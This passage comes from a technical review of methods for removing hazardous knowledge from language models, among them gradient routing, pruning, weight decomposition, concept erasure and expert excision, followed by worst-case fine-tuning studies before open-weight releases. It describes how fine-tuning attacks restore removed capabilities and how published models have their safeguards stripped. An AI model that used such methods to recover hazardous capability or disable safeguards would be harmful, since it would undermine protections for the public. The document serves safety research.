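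In the bilingual experiment, data filtering was noticeably less effective when it missed just 1% of the Spanish text. SGTM gave a better trade-off, because its model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model at any given level of English. However, SGTM considerably weakened the model's English, which finished at roughly the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. When Shilov and colleagues simulated classifiers of varying quality, SGTM's advantage in removing Spanish was greatest for classifiers that caught 40–80% of the Spanish text, and there was no advantage with a classifier that caught all of it.

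The Wikipedia experiment used labels from a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% came from articles classed as biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. They converted each model's loss into a compute penalty. A 95% penalty on biology means the model predicts biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the compute.

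| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models spent the compute they saved on extra general text.

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much, hardly affected related subjects and improved general performance. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical in this setting. They expect larger models to learn more from the few documents that a filter misses, which would favour SGTM, but their own models are too small to show this.

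Caution is also warranted because the experiments used Spanish and Wikipedia biology as stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and biology made up a larger share of the training text than a real hazardous subject probably would. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss. Models of 64 million and 254 million parameters are too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so the experiments don't show whether SGTM removes the ability to answer hazardous questions.

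### The full model also has to be good

A developer who releases one version to experts and another to everyone else needs the experts' version, which keeps the designated weights, to be useful to them. SGTM's default settings failed badly at this. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, meaning it was about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The designated weights in each layer were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons, which are probably too few to learn a whole science when no other weights can learn from biology text.

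Shilov and colleagues got a better balance by enlarging the designated part to 256 neurons and letting biology text update some shared weights. The penalty on biology was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. The full model was much more useful, but the restricted variant now kept more biology than a filtered model. They describe these findings as early because releasing two versions was not the main goal of their study.

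GRAM is designed for this purpose. It lets hazardous text update the core some of the time, so each module can build on general knowledge the core has learned.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report most of their results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls as training goes on. For any other model, they find the point in the baseline's training at which it had the same loss:

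compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to reach the other model's loss) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's own final loss)

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. If a restricted variant finishes with a virology loss that the baseline reached at step 10,000, its compute ratio on virology is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the model predicts text on the subject better than the baseline does.

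The ratio is easier to interpret than a raw difference in loss, because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the last. But a removed subject will rarely have a ratio near zero. Even a model trained without any virology papers can partly predict their text, because it was trained on English and usually on scientific writing about other subjects. The ratio should therefore be compared with that of a model trained on filtered data.

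### GRAM on stories and scientific text

The first GRAM experiment used two million short children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules in a 26-million-parameter model and treated the other 44 as general text. They compared GRAM with five separately trained models, one trained on the general stories alone and the other four on those stories plus a single topic each.

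GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering. On topics with their module switched on, GRAM had an average compute ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for filtering. On removed topics, the ratios were 0.77 and 0.78. The ratios on removed topics are high because a story about aliens has much in common with any other children's story. The effect of switching a module off is clearer in the model's writing. Given an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound outside his home, the model with the alien module on continued with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

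Results on the same stories depend heavily on the settings. The ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on removed ones when topic text never updated the core, and 1.04 and 0.89 when it always did. The developer therefore has to choose between a better full model and a cleaner removal. How often modules run on general text also matters. If a random module runs on every general batch, the core comes to depend on having one, and its ratio on general stories falls to 0.79 once the developer removes all the modules.

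The second experiment was closer to the intended use. Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a private codebase. They processed the scientific papers in the general text in the same way as the specialised ones, so that a gap in performance on virology would reflect the subject and not the layout of academic papers. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP.

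GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and it used the same training compute as a single ordinary run. Virology reached a ratio of about 0.98 with its module fully on. In both experiments, short fine-tuning attacks restored about as much of the removed subject in GRAM models as in filtered ones.

### LoRA adapters as removable modules

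A simpler way to get a removable part is to pretrain a model on general text only, freeze it, and then train one LoRA adapter for each hazardous subject on a mixture of general text and text about that subject. The frozen model is the restricted variant. The developer can add an adapter to give a vetted user the capability, and delete the adapter to remove it.

Roland and colleagues made the LoRA adapters the same size as GRAM's modules and kept the total training compute equal. GRAM and LoRA performed about equally well in the 800-million-parameter experiment. LoRA reached about 0.95 on virology with the virology component switched on. They point out that the conditions suited LoRA, since there was little specialised text and each model trained on the data only once. Adapters may not have enough capacity for a subject with far more to learn.

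The architecture of the added component seems to matter very little. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and trained small MLPs with the procedure they had used for the adapters. Performance changed little when they swapped the components and more when they changed the training procedure.

GRAM and LoRA differed most clearly when several components ran at once. GRAM's virology score was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, even though training had never activated all four together. LoRA became worse on every subject when all four adapters were active. GRAM's result is the basis for the claim that four modules give sixteen configurations from one training run. Roland and colleagues did not report on all sixteen, but the result with all four modules on is encouraging because interference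 should be greatest there.

A developer that wants only one public variant and one full model may not need this advantage. It could train a single adapter on all the hazardous subjects, and its public model would never have trained on text labelled as hazardous. For this kind of release, LoRA looks like a serious alternative to GRAM if the labels are good.

### Training with half the labels missing

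Roland and colleagues then trained 400-million-parameter models after removing the labels from half the training data. The filtered model and the LoRA base model treated all unlabelled text as general, so they trained on the unlabelled half of the virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. GRAM ran and updated every module on unlabelled text, because the researchers assumed the relevant module would learn the most.

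| Method | Removed subjects | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Data filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | 0.85 | about the same as filtering |

These are compute ratios after removing all four subjects. With half the labels missing, the filtered model was still 85% of the way to an ordinary model's performance on the hazardous subjects, while GRAM's removal remained much more effective. Absorption probably explains the difference, although Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly. They also had to make the modules much smaller, at 1.25% of the width of an ordinary MLP, to get good results.

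The labels in this test were missing at random, which is an easier case than real use. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document, such as a hazardous method described in the middle of an ordinary paper. If the labelled text never covers that kind of material, the module may not develop the features needed to absorb it. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research.

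### Larger models

To see how scale affects the methods, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the general text from about one billion to 99 billion tokens, and text on the four specialised subjects always totalled 1% of that amount. Each comparison kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, for filtering, LoRA and GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that a small model's progress on any subject comes mostly from learning how language works, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its progress comes from facts that appear only in specialised text. If that is right, larger models should retain even less of the removed capability, relative to a model trained on everything.

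The comparison with the baseline obscures how capable the larger models remained in absolute terms. As Roland and colleagues acknowledge, they were still better than the smaller models at the subjects they were meant to lack. A 5-billion-parameter model without its cybersecurity module may be far behind its own baseline and still perform better on cybersecurity than a much smaller model without the same module. This matters for anyone publishing weights because the danger from a public model depends on what it can do, and a falling compute ratio does not guarantee that its capability stays below any fixed level.

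The results for the largest models are the least certain, partly because Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on the virology it was supposed to keep also jumped unexpectedly, which they traced to a change in their training code. At smaller sizes, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules and diluted them, and they had compensated by showing the models specialised text three or four times as often. They fixed the leak for the 5-billion run but kept the extra specialised text. In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed subjects, so the main finding about removal probably stands.

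### Removing individual sources

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents NULLs, a related method developed at the same time as GRAM. It works on sources of text, such as a single article or a set of books. Each layer has a shared backbone of neurons that always run and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source's identity determines a pseudo-random selection of sinks, which run on text from that source. Each sink also runs on text from the small share of other sources whose selections include it.

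NULLs doesn't block any gradients. The backbone receives updates from every source, so later updates tend to overwrite a fact that appears in only one source. The sinks for that source are active on far less other text, so they can learn the fact with less interference. Once they predict it well, there is little error left to train the backbone, and whatever the backbone had learned of the fact fades.

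Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about six million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model mostly lost the facts unique to the first article and kept those shared with others. Its performance closely matched that of a model retrained without the article. Negative preference optimisation damaged shared facts about as quickly as unique ones. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for a standard model of the same size.

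This is useful support from a different research group, but the experiments switched sinks off without deleting them, and a user of a published model could switch them back on. If a developer deleted one article's 100 sinks, every other article would lose an average of only 1.25 sinks. Deleting the sinks of 300 articles, however, would remove about 98% of the pool. To remove a broad subject such as virology, the developer would need to define it as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' shared sinks switched off, the model matched one that had never trained on them.

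### From a pretrained model to a usable one

All of these experiments stop at pretraining. A usable model also needs standard post-training, and nobody has yet worked out how to do this for GRAM or NULLs without disturbing the separation. Instruction data that touches on biology could teach the core some of the virology module's content or make the core depend on the module. A developer could delete the modules first and post-train only what remains, but it would have to post-train each variant separately, which gives up some of the saving.

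Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models. Roland and colleagues say doing so would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. A reader commenting on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argued that leading labs would choose between gradient routing and filtering mainly on performance, where filtering had the advantage. GRAM has narrowed that gap considerably, at least in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

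Like the SGTM experiments, the GRAM experiments measured only loss, and it is unclear how well low loss on virology papers predicts the ability to do anything dangerous. Roland and colleagues also note that some hazardous subjects may overlap so much with useful ones that no method, including data filtering, can separate them cleanly.

Finally, a danger that testers discover only in the finished model will have no module to remove. These methods also cannot help the many developers who start from somebody else's pretrained model.

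## The case for cutting parts out of a finished model

A developer cannot build removable modules into a model that is already trained. Filtering the data and training again would be the most direct solution, but *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls this infeasible because of the cost of training a current model. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), from the AI company Reflection, looks for a fix that a developer could apply after an evaluation had flagged a dangerous capability.

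Unlearning leaves every parameter in the model file. If a developer could instead delete the weights that carry a hazardous capability, someone who removed the model's refusals would find little of the capability left. This works only if ordinary pretraining puts the capability in weights that a developer can find and delete without damaging much else.

There is some reason for pessimism about that. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia and used SGTM's gradient masking to separate biology from other subjects by different amounts. One model had no masking, one had it throughout training, and the others had it for the last 20% to 80%. They then ran three ordinary unlearning methods on every model, without deleting any parts. For the same loss of biology, the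 most separated models lost about a quarter as much general performance as the unmasked one under two of the methods, including RMU. Under the third, the unmasked model's loss was only about 1.3 times as large, and the error bars overlapped. Masking may have changed other properties of the models too, but the unmasked model is the one that resembles the models developers actually have.

### Pruning neurons

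The simplest approach is to delete whole neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, called their version selective pruning and tested it mainly on the ability to write code, a powerful skill that is fairly safe to experiment with. They noticed that most neurons output roughly zero on most text, so a neuron that departs from zero on one kind of text probably contributes something there. They usually measured the importance of neuron n for a dataset D by its average absolute activation,

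I(D, n) = (1/|D|) · Σ |z(d)|, summed over every item d in D,

where z(d) is the neuron's output on that item. The score then compares the target text with general text:

Score(n) = I(target, n) / (I(general, n) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averaged 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text would score about 6. At each step, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the highest-scoring 2% of neurons by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. They then rescored the remaining neurons, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of deleted neurons.

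The deletions reduced the targeted ability more than general ability, but they still did far too much general damage. In OPT-6.7B, an open-weight model from Meta, deletions that cut accuracy on code by around 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When deletion stopped at a 5% fall in general accuracy, code accuracy had fallen by only about 35%. Python was also harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to remove virology and keep the rest of biology.

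Toxic language was easier to remove. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons in GPT-2 Large reduced the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3% and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The way a model was trained may affect how well pruning works. When Pochinkov and Schoots deleted neurons from OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the fall in code accuracy and the fall in general accuracy was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, both gaps were about 46 points. Unlike Pythia, OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout makes individual neurons more specialised, though the two families of models also differ in other ways.

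The study did not test whether pruned models could regain their coding ability, because retraining large models was too expensive. Its results show that the deleted neurons mattered for code, but a pruned model might quickly relearn the skill with its remaining neurons. The results also do not show whether pruning removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text that looks like code.

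### Four attempts to find smaller parts

A common objection to pruning is that one neuron often serves several unrelated concepts, and one concept is often spread over many neurons. Proud and Fram tested four methods that look for smaller targets, using harmless facts in models with 67 million to about 2 billion parameters. They compared these methods with untargeted edits such as RMU, which are made without looking for where a fact is stored, and in some tests they also applied the same kind of edit at random places.

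Two of the methods split up the weights themselves. Goodfire, an interpretability company, developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ U_c · V_cᵀ

Each piece of the decomposed model detects one direction in its input, V_c, and writes along one direction in its output, U_c. A second network learns which pieces matter for which text. During training, the procedure removes the supposedly irrelevant pieces in whatever combination would most disrupt the model's output, and the output should stay the same. If the decomposition is good, any one fact should need only a small fraction of the pieces, and a developer could delete the ones specific to that fact.

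Proud and Fram started from a 67-million-parameter model that Goodfire had already decomposed into pieces. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded pieces whose removal would suppress one fact without affecting anything else, then tried six settings on 34 facts. No setting worked, even on the facts used to fit the decomposition. Weak edits left the fact in place, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. The procedure sometimes chose identical pieces for different facts. This was one run on a very small model, but a method that fails on its own training examples is unlikely to do better on new ones.

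Decomposing a whole model also takes a great deal of computing. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, developed a cheaper version, targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which isolates only the pieces that process some chosen text. Everything else goes into one large remainder, Δ:

W = Σ U_c · V_cᵀ + Δ

Training removes varying amounts of Δ on the chosen text, so the small pieces have to reproduce the model's output without it. Training leaves Δ fully in place on all other text.

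Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrated this on a model with 85 million parameters. They deleted the parts specific to two memorised completions, the "np" that follows "import numpy as" in Python code and the "pd" that follows "import pandas as". The model could no longer produce either completion and behaved almost identically on other text. They called this a relatively easy target and expected knowledge about the world to be harder to remove.

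Proud and Fram applied tPD to ten layers of Qwen3-1.7B to remove facts about film directors. Deleting the pieces it identified lowered accuracy on those facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before accuracy on neighbouring film facts also began to fall. RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but they did not check how much damage it did when it lowered accuracy that far, so the comparison is incomplete.

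The chosen pieces had more specific effects than random ones, clearly in one of two decompositions and slightly in the other. So tPD gave some information about where the facts were stored, but not enough to remove them. It may have missed some locations because it covered only part of the network. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that if a model has several redundant mechanisms for one task, the decomposition could reproduce the output using only some of them.

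The third method, PISCES, edits features inside the MLP weights. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that an MLP layer's output is a sum,

MLP(x) = Σ aᵢ · vᵢ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is the fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes when active. A sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, breaks each vᵢ into many simpler features. The developer picks out the features that most strongly promote or suppress words belonging to the concept, and finds the neurons in which those features are strong. In those neurons, the developer changes the feature's value to −μ · m_f, where m_f is its largest value in any neuron and μ sets the strength of the edit. The edited vᵢ then goes back into the model.

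Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, such as Harry Potter and baseball, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On average, the edited models kept 7.7% of their original accuracy on questions about the erased concept. Fine-tuning on related text that did not contain the answers raised this to 65.4%, compared with 93.2% for models edited with RMU.

Proud and Fram saw a similar difference when removing knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning restored the knowledge in most of the RMU models but left the PISCES models below the threshold for recovery. When they applied the PISCES edit to features chosen at random, several of the resulting models also stayed below the threshold, even though the edit had removed less knowledge to begin with.

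This kind of edit may therefore make a model harder to retrain wherever it is applied. The edited models could still learn new facts, since they learned five of eight invented ones, compared with six for the unedited model. Proud and Fram call the test inconclusive because they had not completed the random controls or fully matched the damage from those controls to the damage from PISCES. The test still casts doubt on the earlier result, because none of the four methods that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used for comparison edited random features.

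The last test was on token embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting list of numbers. In a retrained copy of Goodfire's small model, Proud and Fram reset the rows for 140 names, which covered 27 facts. Recall of those facts fell to 6%. When they adjusted the corresponding rows from another model to fit and inserted them, recall returned to around 80%.

The borrowed rows evidently brought some of the facts with them, because they also raised recall from 3% to 60% in a reference model trained on text with those names filtered out. This result therefore doesn't show that the deeper layers had kept all the facts. The method also requires names that are single tokens, and only one of the 307 names checked is a single token in Qwen3's vocabulary.

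There is better evidence for a more careful way of editing embeddings. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, present EMBER, which subtracts only the part of a token's embedding that relates to the concept:

e_t ← e_t − δ · Σ Y_{i,t} · zᵢ, summed over the concept's features

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, zᵢ is a feature shared by a small set of tokens, Y_{i,t} is the amount of that feature in token t, and δ sets the strength of the edit. Suslik and colleagues intend EMBER as an addition to methods that edit the MLP layers. After an attempt to retrain the erased concept into the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their best combination scored 35% on four-choice questions about it, compared with 70–76% for earlier methods. EMBER alone lowered accuracy to 46%, while replacing the embeddings of the tokens it had selected with an average left accuracy at about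 70%, and disturbing them with noise left it at about 77%. These controls show that the form of the edit matters, but because they changed the same tokens, they are weaker evidence about whether EMBER selected the right ones.

Proud and Fram set a reasonable standard for localisation. For the same amount of damage, a method should remove more than an untargeted edit does, and it should hold up better under retraining than the same edit applied at random places. None of the four methods clearly met this standard. Their models were small and their targets were mostly isolated facts, so the results might differ for a broad capability in a large model. But such a capability could easily be harder to isolate.

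The LACUNA experiments suggest that the main obstacle to removing knowledge from a model is finding the weights that hold it. Boglioni and colleagues further trained open models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of fictitious people. They divided the people into six groups, randomly assigned each group its own 5% of the weights in most layers, and let each group's text change only those weights. They then applied current unlearning methods and checked whether these changed the weights that held the details.

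Methods that looked successful from the model's answers were highly imprecise, and later attacks could recover the erased details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the correct locations, it erased the details well and made them much harder to recover. However, the researchers had confined the knowledge to known weights in advance, and an ordinary model may have no comparable set of weights to find.

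### Moving the knowledge first

Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory add new experts to a mixture-of-experts model, move the hazardous knowledge into them, and later delete them. This method, Relocating into Removable Experts (REX), avoids the need to search for where the model stores the knowledge.

The first step is expert expansion. For each original expert i, the developer counts how often the router selects it on hazardous text and on general text, and takes the difference:

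Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general)

In each layer, the developer picks the eight experts with the largest difference between how often they are selected on hazardous text and on other text. Counting selections on hazardous text alone would tend to pick experts that are selected often on all text. The developer copies the eight experts, together with their rows in the router, and adds a little random noise. It then multiplies the originals by a factor of between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model and subject. At full strength, the originals would compete with their copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would severely damage general performance.

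The second step borrows SGTM's rule for masking gradients. Among the experts, hazardous text can update only the new ones, and general text only the original ones. Both kinds of text update the router, while attention and the other shared parts stay frozen. The developer also prevents the router from choosing the new experts on general text, so only the original experts process it. The original experts receive no further training on the hazardous subject, and their knowledge of it should gradually fade. For biology in Qwen3.5, this step took 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text, far less than pretraining needs.

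"Relocation" overstates what happened in most of the experiments. Jin and colleagues tested three models on two subjects each, and in four of these six settings, including biology in Qwen3.5, they set the learning rate of the new experts to zero. The new experts therefore remained slightly noisy copies of old ones, and all their knowledge came from the copying. Training redirected hazardous text towards the copies and weakened the originals.

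The third step, routing differentiation, adds two terms to the loss. The mass loss controls how much of the router's weight goes to the new experts:

L_mass = λ_h · max(0, τ_h − z) on hazardous text

L_mass = λ_s · max(0, z − τ_s) on general text

where z is the average share that the new experts receive, and the λs set the strength of each penalty. For Qwen3.5, τ_h was 0.75 and τ_s was 0.02, so the penalty disappears once the new experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text.

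An expert with a tiny share still takes one of the eight places available for each token. The rank loss therefore acts on the selection itself, again on general text:

L_rank = E[ max(0, m − (s_K − h_max)) ]

Here s_K is the lowest score among the selected original experts, h_max is the highest score of any new expert, and m is a margin of 0.1. The term is zero when every new expert scores at least m below s_K. The published design needs this term because the ban on choosing new experts applies only during training. In ordinary use of the full model, the router scores all of them.

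The training loss is the usual loss for predicting the next token plus these two terms. After training, the new experts received 65–76% of the router's weight on biology text, up from 17–27% just after copying. The shares on cybersecurity text were lower, at 35–47%, probably because there was much less text to train on. On general text, the share reached 20.2% in one model, Intern-S2, well above the 2% target. Deleting the new experts from that model still lowered its MMLU score by only about one point.

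Jin and colleagues next excise the new experts, along with their router rows. They then apply a light round of RMU that changes only the experts' MLPs in three early layers. After that, they put the deleted experts back for standard post-training and remove them again before release.

### How much of the removal comes from the deletion

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods before any post-training, and its scores look impressive. Leaving aside methods that had ruined the model, REX had the lowest hazardous score in three of the six settings and was within five points of the lowest in the rest. General ability mostly held up, with the largest losses in subjects close to the one removed. One exception was Google's Gemma 4, whose score on a school mathematics test fell from 71.4% to 53.6% when the target was cybersecurity.

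To check whether the choice of experts mattered, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from each layer of Intern-S2, keeping the added ones. They did this five times, before the RMU cleanup. The average biology score was 78.9%, almost unchanged from 79.4%, whereas deleting the added experts lowered it to 64.3%. The MMLU score was about 82% in both cases.

REX passes this control, which the methods in Proud and Fram's tests mostly lacked or failed to beat clearly. The control is fairly easy, though, because eight experts picked at random from 256 will include few of those that biology text depends on. Deleting the original experts that biology text uses most would have been a harder comparison.

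The control also shows that deletion leaves much of the knowledge behind, since 64.3% is still far above chance. Jin and colleagues measured the two parts of the removal separately, and the table gives the WMDP scores in per cent. For "RMU only", they applied the same cleanup with the same settings to the original model.

| Model and subject | Original | Excision only | RMU only | Excision and RMU |
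|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 41.6 | 32.4 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 48.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 30.9 | 29.4 |

RMU alone lowered the score more than excision alone in all six settings. For biology in Qwen3.5, excision removed about 35% of the original model's above-chance accuracy, RMU removed 71%, and the two together removed 87%. For cybersecurity in Gemma 4, excision alone removed only about 10%. Much of the drop in the public models' scores therefore comes from unlearning in weights that remain in the file.

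Jin and colleagues argue that the added experts store the target knowledge, because putting them back raises Qwen3.5's biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the RMU cleanup, the same experts raised the score by only 19 points, from 62.9% to 81.8%. The other 29 points or so of the 48-point gain probably reflect knowledge that the remaining weights still held and that RMU then suppressed. With the added experts back in place, the router can send most biology text through them and largely avoid the weights that RMU altered. The experiment shows that the added experts are enough to restore the capability, but not that the rest of the model has lost it.

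The cleanup can also make the full model worse. The version of Intern-S2 with all its experts fell from 79.4% to 61.9% on biology after RMU, and recovered to 78.6% only after post-training. Without that post-training, vetted users would get a considerably weaker model than the original.

A comparison of REX's training steps also shows that every version left most of the biology knowledge in the weights that stay. After excision and before RMU, Intern-S2 scored 64.3% on biology with the full procedure, 68.4% with gradient masking alone, and 70.2% without the routing losses, which seem to help. Without the ban on new experts for general text, it scored 65.9%, close enough to the full procedure's score that the difference could be chance.

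Excision combined with RMU beat RMU alone by 4 to 15 points on biology and 1.5 to 5 on cybersecurity, but it also did more damage. On Qwen3.5 with biology removed, MMLU was 77.2% after both steps and 81.8% after RMU alone. Jin and colleagues used the same settings and amount of hazardous text in both RMU runs but did not match the damage, so a stronger round of RMU on the original model might have closed some of the gap. The better evidence for excision is that further training restored less of the hazardous knowledge after Jin and colleagues had deleted the added experts than after RMU alone.

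## The case for assuming that any capability can be restored

A developer that publishes a restricted variant has to predict how well the removal will withstand strangers' attempts to reverse it. A more cautious developer assumes that no safeguard in the weights will hold, retrains the model to be as dangerous as possible, and bases the release decision on what the retrained model can do. In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI similarly recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

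The record of safeguards so far gives some reason for this caution. Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best safeguard in independent tests resisted only several hundred training steps. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one step can process many examples, and the independent tests covered fine-tuned safeguards, not data filtering. But Casper and colleagues also note that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

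Most users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one capable team can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A safeguard that 99% of users can't remove may therefore give the public little protection.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

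Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) object that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker would retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers tried to find the most harmful use anyone could make of it.

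OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, access to specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI then played the attacker, using its own best training methods to make one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity. It trained each to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in its field. OpenAI also tracks the danger of AI improving itself, but left it out of these tests because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level.

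OpenAI tested whether the retrained model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, with creating a known biological threat. OpenAI used o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below High, as the reference point. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

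The table shows the retrained model's scores on OpenAI's four biology tests. The expert scores come from people with doctorates and laboratory experience, except on the long-form questions, where OpenAI gives only an approximate expert score.

| Test | Expert score | Against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
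| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The model was strong on written knowledge but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had added training to improve this. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. "Below o3" therefore fairly summarizes OpenAI's own tests but slightly understates the model's performance on these four.

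The cybersecurity training achieved very little. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software, the retrained model scored three points below o3, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack unaided. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which more hacking practice did not fix.

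OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open-weight models, but would not substantially advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Thinking Machines' study of Inkling

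Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, took a similar approach with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model released in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal evaluations, testing by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

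Thinking Machines Lab published less evidence than OpenAI. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for reasoning, coding and refusals but none for dangerous capabilities, so outsiders can't tell how close the result was. The card also describes the test models as variants with their refusals suppressed. If that was the main change, the study measured what Inkling could already do, whereas OpenAI also tried to teach its model new skills.

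### Marginal risk

Both companies relied on the idea of marginal risk, which is the difference a release makes:

marginal risk = risk to society with the release − risk to society without it

The second term includes whatever existing models and other technologies already make possible. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had formed by January 2025 that this was the right way to judge the risks of openness. The reasoning is that if people can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere, withholding a model protects hardly anyone and denies the public the benefits of an open release.

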